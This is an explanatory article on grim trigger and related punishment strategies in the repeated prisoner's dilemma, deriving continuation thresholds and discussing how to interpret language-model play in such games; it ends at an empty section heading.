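# Testing whether language models reason about future play: grim trigger and other punishment strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

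## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and what the test is meant to show

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both players score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom the police tempt to testify against each other.

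Meeting the same partner repeatedly changes the problem, because a defection now can bring retaliation later. Grim trigger is the harshest form of retaliation. A player using it cooperates until either player defects, then defects in every later round. Researchers now run the repeated game with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly to find out whether the models take later rounds into account when choosing a move. Grim trigger suits this purpose because a self-interested player facing it has only one reason to cooperate, which is to protect its payoffs in later rounds.

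### A single round

Many experiments use the point values from a computer tournament for which the political scientist Robert Axelrod recruited entrants in 1979. The payoffs are T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
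| **Player defects** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the other defects, the scores are 1 and 0. Defecting is therefore the better choice in a single round, whatever the other player does. But when both defect, they get 2 points in total, compared with 6 if both had cooperated. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than steady cooperation, because each player averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

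Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only their own. A defector who switched alone to cooperation would drop from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could go from 3 points to 5 by defecting.

### Many rounds

Flood and Dresher had the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams play a hundred rounds, and the two often cooperated. When asked about the result, John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, said that rational play in the repeated game can differ from rational play in a single round.

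If the game lasts a fixed hundred rounds, though, nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so two self-interested players both defect there. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists avoid this by ending the game at random. After each round, the game goes on with a fixed continuation probability δ, so its expected length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds, which is ten when δ is 0.9 and two when it is 0.5. The players never know that a round is the last, and at δ = 0.9 a player who has reached round 50 still expects nine more.

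A history is the record of all moves so far. Two rounds can produce 16 histories, and ten rounds can produce more than a million. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines a strategy as a rule that assigns to each history a probability of cooperating or defecting. A simple example is "cooperate unless the other player defected last time." A full strategy also covers off-path histories, which would never occur if everyone followed their strategy. For example, when both players use grim trigger, any history that contains a defection is off-path.

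The continuation value is the expected total payoff from all later rounds, given the history and the strategies in use. Against an opponent who plays grim trigger, with δ at 0.9, cooperating throughout earns 3 points now and has a continuation value of 27, for a total of 30. Defecting earns 5 now, but the opponent then defects for good, and nine expected further rounds at 1 point each bring the total to only 14. With δ at 0.2, the players expect only a quarter of a further round, and defecting earns more, with 5.25 points compared with 3.75 for cooperating. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people play against an AI, gives the threshold value of δ as (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.5 for these payoffs.

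Two grim-trigger players are therefore in Nash equilibrium at δ = 0.9, so repetition can sustain cooperation. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, because cooperating with such an opponent earns 0 instead of 1 in that round and doesn't change the opponent's later play.

A threat is credible only if the player would want to carry it out. Strategies are a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including off-path ones. Two grim-trigger players pass this stricter test at δ = 0.9, because once someone has defected, each expects the other to defect for ever, and defecting is then the best reply. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, does not pass. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once and the other retaliates, they then take turns defecting, which is worth about 26 points to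 the retaliator at δ = 0.9. Ignoring the defection would restore mutual cooperation, worth 30. A self-interested player would therefore prefer not to retaliate, so the threat is not fully credible, even though two tit-for-tat players are in Nash equilibrium at that δ.

### Six strategies after one defection

Six strategies recur throughout the research. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, write each as a memory-one strategy, which consists of an opening move and four replies, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In the table below, C stands for cooperate and D for defect. The player's own move comes first in each pair, so CD means the player cooperated and the opponent defected. The last column gives the player's next six moves after the opponent defects in one round, if the opponent cooperates from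 then on.

| Strategy | Rule | Opening | After CC, CD, DC, DD | Next six moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate in every round | C | C, C, C, C | C C C C C C |
| Always defect | Defect in every round | D | D, D, D, D | D D D D D D |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move | C | C, D, C, D | D C C C C C |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for ever | C | C, D, D, D | D D D D D D |
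| Win-stay, lose-shift | Repeat the last move after T or R, switch after P or S | C | C, D, D, C | D D D D D D |
| Forgiver | Defect only in the round after being exploited | C | C, D, C, C | D C C C C C |

The row for win-stay, lose-shift follows from how the strategy classifies payoffs. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as counting 5 and 3 as wins and 1 and 0 as losses. A player who has just scored 0 therefore switches to defection, scores 5 if the opponent has gone back to cooperating, and keeps defecting. As long as the opponent continues to cooperate, this player is indistinguishable from one using grim trigger. Tit-for-tat and Forgiver are equally hard to tell apart.

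If the opponent defects again immediately after its first defection, both players will have defected in the same round. In the next round, Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift return to cooperation, while tit-for-tat and grim trigger defect again. Always defect makes the same move as grim trigger at that point, but the two can be told apart by their first move, because grim trigger opens with cooperation.

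Forgiver is the least familiar of the six. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) named it in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, after simulating a version of the game in which players sometimes make mistakes. Their populations settled into a few stable patterns. One was a cooperative alliance of strategies dominated by Forgiver, and two were uncooperative, one made up of always defect and the other of grim trigger. The grim trigger result is unsurprising, because players who make mistakes eventually defect by accident, and under grim trigger a single defection ends cooperation permanently.

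### Where grim trigger came from

Game theorists in the 1950s widely knew that endless repetition allows many outcomes, including cooperation, to be Nash equilibria, but nobody had published a proof, so the result became known as the "folk theorem". Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, strengthened it to subgame-perfect equilibrium. Players who care enough about the future can sustain payoffs above those of the one-round equilibrium by threatening to return to that equilibrium permanently if anyone deviates. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means 3 points a round under the threat of 1. Fudenberg and Maskin, who extended the theorem in 1986, wrote that most earlier research on perfect equilibrium had ignored discounting (counting later payoffs for less), and described Friedman's work as an early exception. A continuation probability below 1 has the same effect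 as discounting, because a round that may never happen is worth less than one that certainly will.

Axelrod's 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation* calls grim trigger "Friedman", and a program of that name played in his first tournament. Fourteen invited programs and one that moved at random played each other and copies of themselves in games of exactly 200 rounds. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reproduces the scores. Tit-for-tat won with an average of 504 points a game, and Friedman came seventh with 473.

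Friedman and tit-for-tat did equally well against the eight entries that Axelrod classed as never defecting first, scoring 595 or 600 each time, where 600 is the total for unbroken mutual cooperation. Friedman fell behind tit-for-tat mainly in its games against Downing and Graaskamp. It scored 207 and 307 against them, while tit-for-tat scored 597 against each. That 680-point gap is larger than the overall difference between the two entries. Friedman made up some of it against the random program, scoring 598 to tit-for-tat's 441. Permanent defection is the best response to an opponent whose moves do not depend on one's own, because cooperating with it brings no return.

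The seventh-place finish of Friedman, the grim trigger entry, is weak evidence of how good the strategy is. Rapoport and colleagues recombined the published scores into every possible two-stage tournament with three starting groups, and tit-for-tat won only 11.0% of them and Friedman 4.9%. Nobody can rerun the original contest to check, because only a report of it survives, according to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025). The tournament also put grim trigger at a disadvantage it does not face in the theory. A threat deters only a player who knows of it or guesses it, and the other programs could not learn in advance that Friedman would never relent.

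### What a cooperating model may be doing

If a language model and its partner both cooperate for twenty rounds, five of the six strategies in the table would produce exactly that record, and at least four explanations fit it.

The model may cooperate because it compares the 2 extra points from defecting with the points it would later lose to retaliation, and the loss is larger. The test is meant to detect this ability. But a model that merely copies the last move it saw would also cooperate after seeing cooperation, without considering future rounds.

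Or the model may be repeating a strategy it has read about. Axelrod's tournaments are among the most widely discussed results in social science, so a model's training data almost certainly contains many accounts of tit-for-tat winning them. A model could recognise the game and choose tit-for-tat without comparing any payoffs.

The last possibility is plain agreeableness. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and considerate, and the word "cooperate" may be enough to trigger this behavior. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) provides direct evidence. It reports that when the moves were labeled Cooperate and Defect, the larger models it tested cooperated at or near 100% of the time, whatever the payoffs, but shifted to mixed play when the labels were changed to Circle and Square.

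*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different providers and generations diverge on cooperation, but cooperation rates cannot settle which explanation is right. A low rate is no easier to interpret than a high one. Always defecting is an equilibrium at every δ, so a model that defects may have thought carefully about the future and chosen to defect because it expects its partner to do the same.

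Grim trigger avoids this problem if the experimenter tells the model that its opponent will play it. The model then doesn't have to guess its opponent's strategy, and the best reply depends only on δ. The model should cooperate at 0.9 and defect at 0.2, even though the payoffs, the labels and the opponent's last move are the same in both games. A model that is just being agreeable or copying its opponent has no reason to play the two games differently. The model's play after its own mistaken defection is also informative. A grim-trigger opponent will never cooperate again after that round, so a model that looks ahead should keep defecting. An agreeable model would try to make amends, and a copying model would cooperate for one more round because its opponent's last move was to cooperate.

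Recitation is harder to rule out, because grim trigger is in the textbooks too. A model that plays grim trigger itself is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning about future play than one that responds correctly to it. In Pal and colleagues' basic experiment, GPT-4o's replies matched the grim-trigger row of the table exactly, but a memorised rule, or something like a grudge, would produce the same replies as a calculation.

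A better test is to change a payoff that matters only in future rounds. With δ at 0.6 and the usual payoffs, cooperating with a grim-trigger opponent is worth 7.5 points and defecting is worth 6.5. Raising P, the payoff for mutual defection, from 1 to 2 makes defecting worth 8. The choice in the current round is still between 3 points and 5, because the opponent is about to cooperate. Only the later punishment has become milder, so a model has to take later rounds into account to work out that defecting is now its best move.

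## When permanent punishment makes cooperation pay

A player facing grim trigger can defect for a larger payoff now or cooperate for larger payoffs in every later round. With the usual payoffs, cooperating gives the higher expected total when the probability of another round is above 0.5. The short derivation of this threshold shows which features of the game a model must consider to choose well.

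### Deriving the threshold

A player who cooperates throughout receives R in the current round. The next round takes place with probability δ and brings another R, the one after that takes place with probability δ², and so on. The expected total is R + δR + δ²R + …, which equals R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects receives T in the current round. The opponent then defects for ever, and the best reply is to defect as well, for P in each later round. Those later rounds are worth δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when

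R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Collecting the terms in δ then gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5.

| δ | Expected later rounds | Cooperate throughout | Defect now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 4 | 5.33 | Defect |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 0.9 | 9 | 30 | 14 | Cooperate |

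The same result follows from counting gains and losses. Defecting gains T − R, or 2 points, once, but loses R − P, also 2 points, in every later round. At δ = 0.5, a player can expect an average of one more round, so it breaks even. At δ = 0.9 it can expect nine more, so defecting gains 2 points and loses an average of 18.

A player who would gain by defecting does best to defect immediately. The expected number of rounds still to come never changes, so the comparison between cooperating and defecting is the same in round 50 as in round 1.

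The payoff S does not appear in the formula because a player facing grim trigger never needs to cooperate while the opponent defects. Lowering S from 0 to −10 would not change the best reply to a known grim-trigger opponent, although it would make cooperation riskier with an unknown one. Raising P from 1 to 2, however, lifts the threshold to 2/3, which is why the payoff change described earlier switches the best reply at δ = 0.6.

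Whether a given δ is high enough to sustain cooperation depends on the payoffs. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023) makes different games comparable by rescaling their payoffs so that T is 1 and P is 0. The reward for mutual cooperation becomes r = (R − P)/(T − P), and the condition becomes r + δ ≥ 1. The usual payoffs give r = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5. The lecture slides *ECO2030* (Osborne, 2018) use payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which give r = 2/3 and a threshold of 1/3. At δ = 0.4, grim trigger would sustain cooperation in Osborne's game but not in the usual one.

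No punishment can sustain steady mutual cooperation at a lower δ than grim trigger can, and milder punishments need a higher δ. A player can always get at least P (1 point) in a round by defecting, so an opponent cannot make a defector's later rounds worth less than that.

Less efficient forms of cooperation can still be equilibria when δ is below 0.5. Suppose two players take turns exploiting each other, and a refusal by either leads to permanent mutual defection. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 now, 5 in the next round, 0 in the one after, and so on, for a discounted total of 5δ/(1 − δ²). Refusing is worth 1/(1 − δ). Taking turns is at least as good once δ reaches 0.25, so two models that alternate at δ = 0.3 may both be playing sensibly. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which constant defection is the only equilibrium below 0.5, but that result does not hold for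 payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

### Whether the threat is credible

A scripted opponent punishes automatically, but a self-interested one punishes only if doing so is in its interest when the time comes.

Checking this directly would mean comparing grim trigger with every other strategy after every history. The one-shot deviation principle makes the task manageable. As Osborne states it, strategies in a repeated game with discounting are subgame perfect if and only if no player can gain, after any history, by changing a single move and then returning to their strategy.

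*Repeated Games*, a course handout from the London School of Economics, proves that a player who can gain by departing from a strategy in several rounds can also gain by departing in just one. The proof removes the last departure first. If the gain disappears, that departure was profitable on its own. If some gain remains, the proof removes the departure before it, and so on until only one profitable departure is left.

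The proof needs discounting here because an endless series of departures has no last one. At δ = 0.9, everything after the next 50 rounds is worth at most 0.26 points today, even at 5 points a round. A plan that gains a whole point must therefore still gain something if the player drops every departure after round 50, which leaves only a finite number of departures. Without discounting, the principle can fail. The handout describes a one-person game in which choosing *a* infinitely often earns 1 and any other course earns 0. A player who always chooses *b* cannot gain by switching to *a* once, but would gain by switching permanently.

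Grim trigger requires only two checks, one for when nobody has defected and one for when someone has, because the next move depends only on that. If nobody has, a player who defects once and then returns to grim trigger sets off permanent mutual defection. The table compares this with continued cooperation, which gives a higher payoff when δ is above 0.5.

Once either player has defected, each expects the other to defect in every remaining round. At δ = 0.9, defecting in all of those rounds is worth 10 points. Cooperating once and then defecting is worth 9, because the player gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round and the opponent keeps defecting either way. The loss is 1 point at every δ. Punishing is therefore a best reply, which makes the threat credible.

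This depends on a grim-trigger player also defecting forever after its own defection. Osborne examines a one-sided version, in which players punish only each other's defections. Suppose Ann and Bob both use it, and Bob defects once while Ann cooperates. Ann is now supposed to defect forever, but Bob is supposed to go on cooperating, because Ann has not yet defected. If Ann punishes him, she gets 5 in the next round, Bob then retaliates, and both get 1 in every round after that. At δ = 0.9, her discounted total is 14. If she ignores his defection, they both continue to cooperate and her total is 30.

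Ann chooses between the same two streams of payoffs as anyone considering a first defection. Whenever δ is above 0.5, which is high enough for her threat to deter Bob if he believed it, she would get a lower payoff from carrying it out than from forgiving him. She would therefore rather forgive him, so he has no reason to fear the threat. Under standard grim trigger, however, Bob would keep defecting after his own defection, and Ann would gain nothing by forgiving him.

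The names may cause confusion, because the LSE handout calls the one-sided version "grim trigger" and the version defined here "modified grim trigger". A player who defects by accident would return to cooperation under the one-sided version but keep defecting under the other. An experimenter who describes the strategy to a model should therefore state whose defections trigger the punishment.

### A known last round

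Backward induction means reasoning back from a known last round. For example, in a game of exactly ten rounds, the expected length at δ = 0.9, cooperating throughout against grim trigger earns 30 points. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32, because there is no later round to punish the defection in.

An opponent who works this out will also defect in round ten. If both players cooperate until then, each gets 28 points, but a player who starts defecting in round nine gets 30. The opponent can foresee that too. Defecting one round sooner than the opponent gains 2 points, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round until neither player cooperates at all.

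Threats that nobody would carry out cannot sustain cooperation either, because the result holds for every Nash equilibrium. Osborne proves this by supposing that some round does not end in mutual defection and considering the last such round. At least one player cooperated in it. By defecting in that round and every later one, that player would have gained points immediately and lost none afterwards, because both players were going to defect in the remaining rounds anyway.

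Cooperation fails here because the players have nothing to threaten each other with at the end. Osborne shows this by adding a third move to the game, so that a single round has two equilibria, one worth 1 point to each player and the other worth half a point. The players can then finish with three rounds of the better equilibrium if nobody has defected, and three rounds of the worse one otherwise. Defecting just before these closing rounds earns 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 points, while cooperating earns 3 + 3 = 6, so cooperation lasts until the final three rounds. A single round of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the players can't threaten each other with a worse ending.

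A publicly known upper limit on the number of rounds has the same effect as a fixed length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that if the players ever reached the limit they would defect there, so they would also defect in the round before, and so on back to the start. This argument applies even if the game would probably end sooner. Telling a model that the game continues with probability 0.9 "for at most 20 rounds" therefore reintroduces a last round and, in strict theory, removes the equilibrium the experimenter meant to test.

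Backward induction also requires the players to know when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) withdrew a comparison that didn't meet this requirement. The first release of their study had compared language models' cooperation with the backward-induction prediction of constant defection. The models played 15 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but the prompt gave the current round number and not the total, so they could not reason back from the last round.

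Average cooperation in that game stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15. This is not evidence of either good planning or a failure at backward induction. The models weren't told δ, so each had to guess how likely another round was, and the researchers could not tell whether a model's choices suited its guess.

*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough for cooperation to return. Common knowledge means that both players know the number, both know that the other knows it, and so on.

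### A small doubt about the opponent

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, people play long games of fixed length much as they play games of indefinite length, except in the final few rounds. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that self-interested players could have good reason to do this if one player sees a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat.

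Even a small chance that the opponent plays tit-for-tat can make cooperation pay, as a simplified ten-round example shows. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat with probability q and otherwise always defects. A player who cooperates until the opponent defects, and defects in round ten regardless, earns 32 points against tit-for-tat and 9 against always defect. A player who defects throughout earns 14 and 10. Cooperating at first therefore risks 1 point for the chance of gaining 18, and it is the better of these two plans if q is above 1/19, or about 5%. In a game of a hundred rounds, a probability of about 0.5% is enough.

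Kreps and colleagues also let the other player be self-interested too, instead of a fixed defector. If it becomes common knowledge that this player is self-interested, backward induction leads both players to defect for the rest of the game. Defecting against a partner who had just cooperated would reveal this, because a tit-for-tat player never does that. While many rounds remain, keeping the partner in doubt is worth more than the 2 points from exploiting the partner once, so the self-interested player imitates tit-for-tat.

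With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their formula implies that the imitation is certain while more than 6/q + 2 rounds remain, which is 62 rounds if q is 0.1. This threshold does not depend on the game's total length, so in a game of a thousand rounds the imitation lasts for at least the first 938.

The guarantee is much weaker for short games. In a 15-round game, like the one Pechon-Elkins and Chun used, it does not cover even the first round unless q is above 46%. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may well be rational at lower values of q, but their theorem does not prove it.

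In the last round, defecting earns more whatever the opponent does, and no later round can make up for the points lost by cooperating. A model that cooperates in a round it knows is the last is therefore not maximising its own points, regardless of what it believes about its opponent. Cooperation in the early rounds of the same game is much harder to fault, because many chatbots cooperate readily and a model may have good reason to expect its opponent to return cooperation.

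Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this account on people and found that it predicted their behavior well. But the prediction depends on what the players suspect about each other. In a variant by Kreps and colleagues, a player may suspect that the opponent enjoys mutual cooperation for its own sake. Lasting cooperation then requires both players to have this suspicion, and even then the game also has equilibria without it.

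Fudenberg and Maskin proved more generally that, in a long enough game, self-interested players can sustain almost any average payoffs above what each can guarantee alone, provided they suspect the right kind of irrationality in their opponent. The probability they assign to that irrationality can be arbitrarily small. Almost any pattern of play in the early rounds is therefore compatible with self-interest under some suspicion, so an experimenter who does not know what a model believes about its opponent cannot use those rounds to judge its reasoning.

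### What counts as a mistake

A randomly ending game raises a similar difficulty because it usually has many equilibria. *CoopEval* (2026), which benchmarks language models on ways of sustaining cooperation, uses grim trigger to prove a result like Friedman's, that repetition can sustain mutual cooperation in subgame-perfect equilibrium once δ is high enough.

The theorem shows that rational players can cooperate, but not that they must. Folk theorems also allow equilibria in which the players cooperate in half the rounds, or in a tenth of them. Always defecting is an equilibrium at every δ, and the one-shot deviation principle confirms that it is subgame-perfect.

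Concluding that a player must cooperate requires an assumption about what each player expects the other to do, which the threshold of 0.5 does not include. Schaefer notes that in experiments with people, the theoretical condition has been a poor predictor of when cooperation emerges.

A high δ alone therefore never makes defection a mistake, but cooperation is a mistake whenever δ is below 0.2, whatever the player believes about the opponent. In any later round, a player can receive at most 5 points and can guarantee itself at least 1 by defecting, so cooperating now can improve a later round by at most 4 points. Cooperating also gives up at least 1 point in the current round. When δ is below 0.2, the player expects fewer than 0.25 further rounds on average, so the possible improvement is worth less than 1 point and can't make up for that loss.

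How much an experimenter can conclude from a model's move therefore depends on the information the model has. The table is for a model whose goal is to maximise its own expected points.

| What the model knows | Which move is a mistake |
|---|---|
| The opponent plays grim trigger, nobody has defected, and δ is above 0.5 | Defecting |
| The opponent plays grim trigger, nobody has defected, and δ is below 0.5 | Cooperating |
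| The opponent plays grim trigger, and someone has defected | Cooperating, at any δ |
| The current round is the last | Cooperating |
| Nothing about the opponent, and δ is below 0.2 | Cooperating |
| Nothing about the opponent, and δ is 0.2 or higher | Neither move, taken alone |

Many self-play experiments belong in the last row. If two copies of a model always defect against each other at δ = 0.9, each can expect 10 points, compared with 30 under mutual cooperation. Even so, neither copy could have done better by changing only its own moves.

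## Shorter punishments and the continuation each one needs

Players who return to cooperation after punishing for a while deter defection less than grim trigger does, so a self-interested partner will cooperate only if the game is more likely to continue than grim trigger requires.

### Punishments that end

Suppose that after any defection both players defect for k rounds and then cooperate again. The defector gains T − R at once. In each of the next k rounds the defector gets P instead of R, and those rounds take place with probabilities δ, δ² and so on up to δᵏ. After that, payoffs are the same as if nobody had defected. Defecting therefore brings no gain when

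T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain from defecting once and the loss in each round of punishment are both 2, so the sum of the powers of δ must reach 1. A single round of punishment is enough only if δ = 1, in a game that never ends. Two rounds need a δ of about 0.618, three need 0.544 and four need 0.519. When the punishment is permanent, the sum is δ/(1 − δ), which gives the grim-trigger threshold of 0.5. Adding a second round lowers the threshold by 0.38, while all the rounds after the third together lower it by only 0.044.

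These threats are credible for the same reason as grim trigger's: cooperating during the punishment would lose a point and shorten nothing.

One round of punishment is not enough in this version of the game only because defecting gains so much. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 in Osborne's lecture slides, a player gains 1 point by defecting and loses 2 in a round of punishment, so one round is enough if δ is at least 0.5.

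### Tit-for-tat

A tit-for-tat player doesn't count rounds, and retaliates until the other player cooperates again. To end the retaliation, a defector has to cooperate against a defecting opponent for one round and accept S. The defector then receives 5, 0, 3, 3 and so on, instead of 3 in every round. That is a gain of T − R now and a loss of R − S in the next round, so the defection doesn't pay if

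δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S),

which is 2/3 for the usual payoffs. A defector who never makes amends gets P in every later round, exactly as under grim trigger, and that course stops paying at 0.5. Tit-for-tat has to deter both courses, so its threshold is the higher of the two. S matters here, although it had no effect on the grim-trigger threshold. Lowering S from 0 to −1 makes amends more expensive and brings the tit-for-tat threshold down to 0.5.

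A self-interested player would carry out the threat only when δ is at most 2/3. Above that, as shown earlier for δ = 0.9, the player does better to forgive a lone defection than to start the cycle 5, 0, 5, 0. But the threat deters defection only when δ is at least 2/3, so both conditions hold only when δ is exactly 2/3.

Even when δ is exactly 2/3, tit-for-tat fails after both players have defected. It requires them to keep defecting forever, at 1 point a round, but a player who cooperated once would get 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, which is worth more whenever δ is above 1/4. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore not in subgame-perfect equilibrium at any δ with these payoffs. If T + S equalled R + P, the two critical values would be the same, and the players would be in subgame-perfect equilibrium at that one δ.

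### Win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver

Both strategies return to cooperation after a round of mutual defection, so a persistent defector faces only one round of punishment before it can exploit them again.

Someone who always defects against either strategy gets 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. That averages 3 points a round, the same as steady cooperation, but each 5 comes before the 1, and the game may end in between. At δ = 0.9, constant defection is worth 31.05 points and cooperation 30. The condition is the same as for a single round of punishment, so the two are equal only at δ = 1.

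The table shows the most profitable single breach of cooperation, or one tied for it, near the threshold of each rule.

| Response to a defection | Defector's payoffs | Condition | Critical δ | Subgame perfect at or above it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, … | δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) | 0.5 | Yes |
| Three rounds | 5, 1, 1, 1, 3, … | δ + δ² + δ³ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) | 0.544 | Yes |
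| Two rounds | 5, 1, 1, 3, 3, … | δ + δ² ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) | 0.618 | Yes |
| Tit-for-tat | 5, 0, 3, 3, 3, … | δ ≥ the larger of (T − R)/(R − S) and (T − R)/(T − P) | 0.667 | No |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5, 1, 3, 3, 3, … | δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) | 1 | Yes |
| Forgiver | 5, 1, 3, 3, 3, … | δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) | 1 | No |

No deterministic memory-one strategy can produce the two-round or three-round punishment, because a player who remembers only the last round cannot tell the first round of mutual defection from the second.

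### When a move goes wrong

These thresholds assume that players make the moves they intend and see each other's moves correctly. Suppose instead that two grim-trigger players each make the wrong move 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of them slips in a given round is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The first accidental defection therefore comes in about round 50 on average, and it ends cooperation for good. If a player misreads the other's move instead, the first defection comes in the round after the misreading.

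This matters more in longer games, since about 17% of games contain a slip at δ = 0.9 and about 67% do at δ = 0.99. Slips barely raise the threshold, from 0.5 to about 0.51, but they lower the payoffs. At δ = 0.9, each grim-trigger player can expect 26.9 points instead of 30. The players would do better to punish for only two rounds, which would raise the expected payoff to 29.3 points each and still deter deliberate defection.

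Zagorsky and colleagues measured the loss in their version of the game, where the players move in turn. With a 5% error rate and 100 moves each, two grim-trigger players earned 28.1 points apiece, out of a possible 200, and two Forgivers earned 174.8. Which strategy prevailed in the simulated populations depended on the payoffs. When the benefit of receiving cooperation was three times the cost of giving it, 77% of the populations settled into the alliance led by Forgiver and 18% into grim trigger. When the benefit was twice the cost, 33% settled into the alliance and 52% into grim trigger.

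Forgiver's success here depends largely on the players taking turns. In the alternating game, two Forgivers recover from a mistake within three rounds, while pairs using tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift do not recover until another mistake happens. Most tests of language models use simultaneous moves. In these games, if one of two Forgivers defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round while the first cooperates. The first then retaliates, and they keep taking turns defecting until another mistake breaks the cycle. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift in these games both defect for one round after a mistake and then resume cooperation.

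When each rule plays a copy of itself in a very long simultaneous game with 1% errors and the usual payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift averages 2.95 points a round, Forgiver 2.74, tit-for-tat 2.25 and grim trigger 1.03. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from errors best of the four, but its deterrent is tied for the weakest in the table.

### Forgiving and contrite rules

Generous tit-for-tat leaves some defections unpunished. The version among the scripted opponents in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* forgives 10% of them at random. After a slip, two such players retaliate nine times on average before one of them forgives and cooperation resumes. However, a deliberate defector also escapes punishment one time in ten, which raises the threshold for δ from 0.667 to 0.741. At δ = 0.9, a player could forgive up to about 26% of defections without making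 it profitable for the opponent to defect.

Contrite tit-for-tat separates justified defections from unjustified ones. A player who defects without provocation, deliberately or by accident, must then cooperate for one round, and the other player's defection in that round counts as justified. The offender gets 5, 0, 3, 3 and so on, so the threshold is again 2/3, but this threat is credible. The victim prefers to punish because defecting earns 5 points and forgiving earns 3. The offender also prefers to accept the punishment, since refusing earns 1 point and the round of cooperation is still required afterward. At δ = 0.9, accepting at once is worth 27 points to the offender and refusing once is worth 25.3.

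Contrition works only if the players agree on what happened. If Ann misreads Bob's cooperation as a defection, she defects, believing the punishment is justified. Bob sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates. Ann treats his retaliation as a new offence, and the two trade retaliations as ordinary tit-for-tat players would.

An experimenter can also introduce the possibility of mistakes by mentioning it. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) points out that a player who knows the other player sometimes makes mistakes could treat a single defection as a mistake and forgive it. Forgiving in that case is not evidence that a model lacks foresight, unless the model knows that its opponent plays grim trigger.

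### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Sometimes players cannot see each other's moves and have to infer them from a noisy result. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose members cannot observe each other's output. They see only the market price, which falls when a member overproduces but also when demand is weak. The firms settle on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all produce their one-round equilibrium output for a fixed number of periods, then go back to restricting output.

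In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so every firm knows that weak demand caused the price war, yet they all still fight it. If they ignored low prices, a firm could overproduce without setting off a price war and would no longer have a reason to hold back. A firm also gains nothing by staying out of the war, because the others are already playing their one-round equilibrium.

Green and Porter give an example in which the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in a normal week and each punishment lasts ten weeks, which leads to roughly one price war a year. They note that these figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight industry of the 1880s. Under grim trigger, the same false alarms would end the cartel permanently after an average of 40 weeks.

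Another objection to Friedman's model is that the threat works so well that nobody ever sees it carried out. In a noisy game, players do carry out punishments, and a stretch of mutual defection followed by renewed cooperation may be part of a stable arrangement. An experimenter who adds noise to a test should therefore not count every such stretch as a failure to cooperate.

### The worst credible punishment

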